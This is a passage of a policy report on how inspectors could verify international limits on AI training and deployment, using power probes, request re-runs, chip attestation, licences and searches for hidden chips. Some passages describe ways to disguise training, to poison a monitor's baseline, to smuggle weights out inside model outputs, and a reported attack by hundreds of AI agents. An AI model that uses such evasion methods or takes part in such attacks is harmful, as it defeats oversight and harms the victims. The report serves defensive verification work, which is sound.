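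| Taps on network cables | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Power meters and other physical sensors | More activity than the declared work explains | Imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Orders to run the model in secret | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions in the provider's account | Staff may lie well |
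| National intelligence | Evidence the provider tried to hide | Other countries can't easily check it |

The three layers that rely on people could start first. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors open an office near the company and that relevant employees all visit it regularly for the same length of time, so that a whistleblower doesn't stand out. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, where they could question employees and examine the hardware by hand.

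These methods are probably weaker for a deployment limit than for a training cap. Google listed 1,254 contributors to its first Gemini model, and many of them would notice an illegal training run. Loading an existing model onto a few hundred extra servers might take only a handful of engineers.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Baker and colleagues' method for finding undeclared work in a known data centre is called compute accounting. Inspectors measure how many hours the chips were active, for example with an electricity meter on each server's power supply. They then calculate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

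chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Suppose a provider has 10,000 more chips that run for 240,000 chip-hours a day, and declares that they perform 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP of inference a day with a small, permitted model. If the inspector assumes 30% utilisation, the declared work accounts for all 240,000 chip-hours. But if the provider actually reaches 45%, the work takes only 160,000 chip-hours, which leaves a third of the chips' time free for the grandfathered model. If the inspector instead assumes 45% and the provider reaches only 30%, an honest provider seems to be hiding something, because a third of its chips' time is unexplained.

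Power readings can narrow this gap, since a chip uses more electricity when it does more arithmetic. However, power use also depends on temperature, number format and how much data the chip fetches from memory. Inference is easier to account for than training, because the chips normally perform only the operations the job requires. Training software often repeats calculations to avoid storing the results, which adds extra operations. Even so, Baker and colleagues think methods based on external measurements are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared work.

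Inspectors could also fill the memory that a hidden model would need. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a method that might work, in which each chip generates a large block of random-looking data from a known starting number and stores it. The inspector then requests random pieces, which the chip can return quickly only if the data is in its memory. According to the post, this is probably practical, but nobody had yet demonstrated a robust version.

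That figure is high because the post is mainly about hidden training, which might need only a one-gigabyte model. A large grandfathered model is easier to exclude. If the declared work and the filler data take up 95% of a 640-gigabyte server, 32 gigabytes are left. A 400-gigabyte model would have to be spread over 13 servers, which would slow it down and create unusual traffic between them.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a similar test of a chip's arithmetic. The inspector sends the chip large matrix multiplications, or long calculations in which each step needs the previous result, and times the answers. A late answer suggests that the chip was doing something else. However, the chip can't serve customers at full speed while it is solving the inspector's problems.

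### What power use reveals about the work

Power measurements can also help inspectors tell training from inference. Each training step ends by updating the model's weights, which never happens in inference, and the update leaves a pattern in the electric current. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current in five-second samples while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

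They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, testing each disguise against a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but between 48% and 88% under the fourth, which scatters small weight updates through ordinary inference. Adding a rule that looks for a brief dip in power during the update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. An external probe also has the advantage that the inspector owns it, whereas a chip's own power readings pass through software that the provider controls and could use to fake them.

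*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what permitted work looks like and flags everything else, so the inspector doesn't have to anticipate every disguise. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained disguised training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds.

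The monitor's weak point is the recording of permitted work, which the inspector has to make on the provider's chips. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training. It raised no false alarms that might have warned the inspector, and it still flagged openly run training, so testing it with that didn't expose the problem either.

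A single power meter for a whole data centre might detect large training runs without the millions of probes needed to monitor every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls at the same rate. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute recordings. The best disguise they found hid 13% of runs from a full day of monitoring, but in small experiments, training with it took nearly twice the computation, or more, to reach the same result. The method still needs testing in a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm would trigger it.

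These results are more useful for enforcing a training cap than a deployment limit, because a provider that breaks a deployment limit runs extra inference rather than training. Kimpson's approach could in principle detect the wrong model as well as the wrong kind of work. But all of his AI workloads used one small 168-million-parameter design, so his tests don't show whether power readings can distinguish one model's inference from another's.

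### Re-running a sample of requests

A more direct way to check which model produced an answer is to run the same request again on hardware the inspector trusts. The two answers will often differ even if the provider is honest. Chips round numbers as they add them up, so adding them in a different order can change the result slightly, which can be enough to change the next token. In one experiment, 1,000 runs of the same request produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always choose the most likely token.

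*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes how an inspector can check a provider's outputs by re-running the model, even though models usually choose each token partly at random. If the provider and the inspector use the same random numbers, more than 98% of their tokens match. Where the tokens differ, the inspector calculates how far the provider's token was from being chosen in the re-run. Rounding errors produce only small gaps, so a larger average gap over many tokens means that the provider used a different model or different settings.

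With the false-alarm rate held at 1%, the method needed about 300 tokens to almost perfectly identify models compressed to 4 bits. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method worked less well when the inspector used different chips from the provider. For one of the three models tested, it then failed to reliably detect the smallest changes, such as slightly more randomness in the choice of tokens. A variant that also compares the model's internal calculations needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit version, but it requires the provider to record extra data while serving the model.

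Customers usually worry that a provider is secretly using a cheaper model than the one they paid for. An inspector enforcing a deployment limit worries instead that the provider declares a small permitted model but answers requests with the larger grandfathered one. The same test covers both cases, and a completely different model should be much easier to detect than a compressed copy of the declared one.

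Checking a sample would take little compute. Inspectors already have the full answer and can process all its tokens together, which is three to five times faster than generating them. If inspectors checked one in every 10,000 of the example service's tokens, or 130 million a day, a single server with eight chips could do the work in about an hour.

Re-running a model's answers to check them also makes it harder to smuggle its weights out of a data centre. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers a thief who hides the weights in the answers. If the service sends out a terabyte of data daily, the thief could steal a one-terabyte model in about a day. The check left less than 0.5% of that traffic usable for hidden data, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, so the theft would take more than 200 days.

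Re-running requests can't reveal requests that nobody recorded, so inspectors still need compute accounting or taps on the network cables. It also requires the provider to store some of its users' prompts. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting them after a few days and letting large customers keep their own logs. Inspectors could choose the sample from coded fingerprints of the requests, without seeing the text. Both sides would need to protect the server that re-runs the requests, the inspector by controlling the hardware and the provider by controlling what information leaves.

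Cryptography could in theory let a provider prove that a particular model produced an answer without sharing prompts or weights. But Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a commercial service.

### Certificates from the chips

Inspectors can also use attestation, in which a chip signs a certificate stating which model it ran, on what input and with what output. The chip signs with a secret key it holds, so inspectors can check the signature without trusting the provider. Parts of this system already exist. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced chips with the necessary security features, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot project to test a model confidentially.

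The certificates also have to be complete, because a provider could delete any that show a violation. Baker and colleagues outline a solution in which chips start only with approved software that records every job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests adding up the records for a whole data centre and comparing the total with the data centre's capacity. If the two match, no computation is missing from the records. Complete records would verify a deployment limit almost directly, because they would show how much of the data centre's computation went to the grandfathered model.

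All of this depends on the keys staying secret, and the security of today's chips gives little reason for confidence that they will. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of these features in 2024. A government could put much more effort into an attack, and it would have physical control of the chips. Manufacturers often can't fix hardware flaws after sale. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. At the same price per chip, replacing only the 10,000 chips in a fixed set would cost $300 million, but the provider still couldn't prove that its other chips weren't running the model.

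### Licences that run out

The methods described so far can reveal a breach but can't stop one. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes a metered licence that could stop a breach. A regulator authorises a chip to perform a set amount of inference, measured in time, FLOP or possibly tokens, after which the chip needs a new licence. Several governments could share control by requiring, for instance, signatures from five of seven governments.

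*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a similar system, offline licensing, in which a chip without a valid licence shuts down or continues at reduced speed. The licence could also count memory transfers. That may suit inference better than counting arithmetic operations, because chips generating text spend much of their time fetching weights from memory.

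Under the fixed-chip design, a provider can do more work by keeping its chips busier. Licences could prevent this. The example service performs 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip each day, so each chip would receive a daily licence for that amount. If only one model may use the chips, the meter would only have to count operations, without identifying which model performed them.

Daily licences would let regulators stop a service within a day. Monthly licences would let a provider keep running for weeks after a breach, but a technical fault or a dispute between governments would be less likely to cut off users by accident.

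One way to enforce Aguirre's speed limit is to give each chip a list of the other chips it may exchange data with. This limits the size of a connected group of chips but not the number of groups.

Sources disagree about whether current chips can do any of this. Aguirre writes that these chips already have the hardware for a first version. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, also thinks the fastest route is to update the chips' built-in software, using their existing security hardware. Al Ramiah and colleagues, in their "pause button" proposal *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), instead expect that manufacturers would have to build licensing into future chips, and warn that people might forge licences. Both views may be right, since a software update might be enough to control an ordinary company but not a government determined to break it.

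Petrie's own design, for new chips, places thousands of small security blocks throughout the chip. Each block independently checks the licence and can stop essential operations, so an attacker would have to disable every block without damaging the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the number in an H100.

A third option is to add a secure processor next to each existing chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version would take less than two years to design and test, after which data centres could install it. They wrote that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. An agreement that started soon would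 therefore have to rely mainly on counting chips, metering electricity, re-running requests and questioning staff.

Licensing and remote shutdown are not yet standard parts of proposed agreements. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include switches that can disable chips, three include licensing through a chip's built-in software, and two include restrictions on a chip's FLOP/s.

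### Responding to a breach

Many discrepancies will have innocent explanations, such as a faulty meter or a software update that changed a model's answers. Baker and colleagues therefore propose increasingly severe responses. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts like those used in arms control. If the answer didn't satisfy them, they could check more requests and interview more staff, and then ask to see code or data that is normally confidential. In an extreme case, they could demand that the provider switch off some or all of its chips while they investigate.

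Licences would allow milder penalties. If a provider exceeded its allowance by 5% in one month, the regulator could deduct the excess from the next month's licences. After a second breach, it could issue licences for only a day at a time, and after a third it could withhold them.

The last resort is to cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable because an operator can disconnect every chip in a facility from a single point. But the operator has to cooperate or be forced to. If a government has ordered the operator to breach the limit, inspectors can report that the chips are still running, but only pressure from other governments could get them switched off.

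A rival state could also abuse the power to withhold licences, using a minor violation as an excuse to shut down a service that another country's companies and hospitals depend on. Requiring several governments to agree before a licence is withheld would reduce this risk. Baker and colleagues also describe a weaker system in which a few of the provider's own chips issue the licences and inspectors monitor all communication with those chips. The inspectors would know about every licence but couldn't refuse one.

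False alarms are a good reason not to automate any of these penalties. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day.

The simulated facility meter does much better when it combines a whole day of readings. It detected 87% of runs that used the best disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If a provider hid training on one day in every 1,000, the meter would produce an average of 0.87 correct alarms and one false alarm every 1,000 days, so slightly more than half of its alarms would be wrong. An alarm would therefore justify sending an inspector or re-running more requests, but not switching off a service that millions of people use.

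## Copies run outside the declared data centres

Inspectors can only meter or switch off chips they know about, so a deployment limit also depends on stopping people from running the model elsewhere. This is harder than stopping them from training an equally strong model. Suppose a grandfathered model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as Nesov guesses for Claude Fable 5. A hidden facility with 10,000 H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as Meta's did, would need nearly two and a half years to train its equal, and sixteen H100s would need about 1,500 years. Anyone who has the weights can load a copy onto a single server and run it the same day. Copying leaves the original in place, so an inspector who checks it will find nothing missing.

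Running a model is also easier to spread over many sites than training, because each replica works on its own. This difference may shrink. Scher and Thiergart expect that developers will be able to train one model across, say, 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, at an extra cost a state could afford. A low training cap is also easier to break in secret, since 10,000 hidden H100s could reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days.

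*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, states could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years. The outlook is worse for copies run at undeclared sites.

### Undeclared facilities

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: preventing violations in monitored facilities, making sure new chips go to those facilities, and finding chips that already exist elsewhere. They expect the first two to remain manageable even if violations come to require much less computing power. Only a few companies can make the main parts of an advanced AI chip, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. As the required computing power falls, finding hidden chips becomes intractable first, because smaller facilities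 are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check.

Epoch AI has located the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The share is low partly because Epoch looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.1 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of these as well, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone.

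Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need. The main clue is the cooling equipment. A facility of this size can fit into 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have large cooling towers. With 1,000 chips, the equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and with 100, nothing distinctive is visible from outside. Smaller data centres are also harder to identify from electricity records. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these.

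The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis, in which an image classifier found every facility above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, since they also have informants and intercepted messages. But the figure is for facilities that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Scher and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic. They think 10,000 chips would probably be easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty only below 100.

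A detection limit in megawatts also lets more computing go undetected each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation chips perform per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 every year. After three years at that rate, a facility could do the work of 41,000 H100s with the power that 10,000 use today.

### What hidden chips could run

In the earlier example, each H100 runs 30 instances of a model with 100 billion active parameters, assuming 30% utilisation and 50 tokens per second for each instance. The weights take up 400 gigabytes of memory on every eight chips, which leaves each instance one gigabyte of working memory, enough for a chat. If agents need ten gigabytes each, the same chips can hold only a tenth as many instances.

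| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Chance of finding the site | Chat instances | Agents with 10 GB each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very high | 3 million | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | High, unless the owner hides it well | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Uncertain | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Low | 3,000 | 300 |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | Exempt from monitoring in MIRI's draft | 480 | 48 |

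Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip exemption because 16 chips are too few for a large training run to be practical, and because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many. But the exemption still allows a lot of inference. In the example, 16 chips produce 2.1 billion tokens a day, about as many as the Claude agents wrote for the second Fermat proof. They could generate the 8 billion tokens of a distillation dataset like DeepSeek's in four days. A cap on compute per task or a ban on distillation would therefore be almost impossible to enforce against someone who had the weights and 16 chips.

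A hundred separate owners with 16 chips each could together run 48,000 chat instances. The draft forbids owners from splitting up a larger cluster to avoid monitoring, or from networking small sets of chips so that they work together. These rules protect a training cap fairly well, because training depends on the connections between chips, but unconnected sets are just as useful for running separate instances.

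The largest models might not fit under the exemption. At one byte per weight, 16 H100s can hold at most 1.28 trillion weights, and that leaves no room for working memory. But the draft measures chips only by arithmetic performance, so chips with the same speed but more memory could hold a larger model or more agents. An agreement that limited deployment would also need to cap the memory of unmonitored clusters.

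With 480 instances, nobody could displace many workers or run a popular service. But harms that need only one copy, such as help with a biological weapon, would be possible, and so would a sizeable hacking operation. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI had launched tens of thousands.

With 300,000 instances, a state could run a very large spying or fraud campaign. It could also assign 60 instances to AI research for every technical researcher at the leading companies. The total is 30 times the 10,000 cooperating agents in the earlier example of runaway growth. The instances would still have little direct effect on a world labour force of more than three billion, even if each did the work of several people.

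### Stolen weights

A thief needs both the weights and enough chips to run them. RAND, an American research organisation, has studied how companies could protect weights against different kinds of attackers. The most capable attack on its scale is an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to a billion dollars. Scher and Thiergart warn that building defences against such an attack could take many years. They also expect operations of this size to become much more common once AI agents can do the work of human experts.

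The shortage of chips limits what most thieves could do. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia would not make money by offering a stolen model to the public, because it lacks the hardware to compete with OpenAI on price. He says a strong model that was not already on sale might be an exception. A tight deployment limit could create similar conditions. If the limit pushed the legal price far above the cost of running the model, a thief could undercut that price even with expensive or inefficient hardware.

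A public service running a copied model would be easy to notice, and analysts could compare its answers with those of the original. Private use is a bigger problem, because a government that stole a model for its own hackers would need no customers and might need only a few servers.

### Models with public weights

If a grandfathered model's weights are already public, people can run copies without stealing them, and many uses are legitimate. After the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face analysed the evidence with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware, so no outside provider would have counted the tokens. In the discussion under Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a reader quotes the company's explanation that running the analysis this way kept the attacker's data and the stolen login details inside its own systems.

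An agreement could still limit an open model when it runs on monitored hardware. Inspectors could count its use in declared data centres and require cloud companies to report it, which would cover most large-scale use. Inspectors could not track smaller users, and some open models are small enough to run on a laptop.

Open models also weaken limits on closed ones, because customers who can't get enough access to a closed model can switch to an open one. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, researchers say China's embrace of open weights is narrowing its gap with the United States. A strict training cap would slow this by preventing developers from training stronger open models. But the best open models that existed when the cap took effect would remain available, so limiting a closed model makes the most sense when that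 model is much more capable than those open ones.

### Whether hidden use leaves a trace

Scientists have used atmospheric measurements to detect hidden violations of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It required countries to end production of CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018, scientists reported that the amount in the air was falling more slowly than expected, which implied that somebody was still producing thousands of tonnes a year. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell again. They could measure the gas without entering the country responsible because CFC-11 lasts for decades and spreads around the world. Even so, the discovery came about five years after emissions had begun to rise. Inference leaves no comparable trace. The electricity it uses and the heat it produces look much like those of other computing,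 and its effects don't build up anywhere that outsiders can measure. Its output may spread widely, but even if analysts could tell which model wrote a text, they couldn't tell whether it came from a hidden copy or a declared one. The closest equivalent is to compare the number of chips produced with the number declared. A gap shows that some chips are missing, but not where they are or what they are running.

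### Limiting most use without catching every copy

A deployment limit could still restrain most use, because a company can't sell a model to millions of people in secret. Even if grandfathered models were running on all of the roughly one million unaccounted-for chips, that would be only 5% of the world's frontier AI chips.

The limit also doesn't have to make cheating impossible. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post, applies a result from cryptography to states that want to keep their violations secret. Such a state has no reason to cheat if

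probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

If a state would lose five times as much from being caught as it hopes to gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 20% makes its expected loss larger than that gain. A hidden service has to keep running to be useful, which gives inspectors, informants and intelligence agencies more time to find it. With a 10% chance of discovery each year, the chance over five years is 41%. The risk of detection would not deter a government that expects to finish an attack within a week, or a thief who has nothing to lose.

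Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. This objection is strong for hacking, weapons and AI research, which need few instances, but weaker for the displacement of workers, which depends on total use. Negotiators could also allow for hidden use when they set the limit. If they were willing to accept 500,000 instances in total and thought that inspectors might miss 300,000, they could allow 200,000 in declared data centres. Honest users would then have 300,000 fewer instances available, even if nobody was running hidden copies.

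Hidden capacity should shrink over time if inspectors track all new chips. Most AI chips stay in use for only a few years, and the owner of a secret facility would have no legal source of replacements. Koopmanschap and Barten note that, with complete tracking, inspectors would only have to search for hidden chips when the agreement begins. Better software could offset part of the decline by raising the output of the old chips.

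### Secure storage of weights

Keeping the weights secure would reduce the problem, since hidden chips can't run a model that their owner doesn't have. Scher and Thiergart would do this by keeping the weights in one or a few closely watched data centres, and say it "may be the only chance to monitor inference". The security would have to work against the developer's own staff, and other countries would need a way to check it. Baker and colleagues describe encrypting the weights so that only monitored chips can decrypt them. A stolen file would then be useless without one of those chips, but the scheme relies on security features that a state may be able to break.

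Secure storage is much less reliable for a model already in wide use. Inspectors can watch a provider delete its declared backups, but the provider can't prove that it has no others. Secure storage works better for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, if its developer has kept the weights in a few places from the start.
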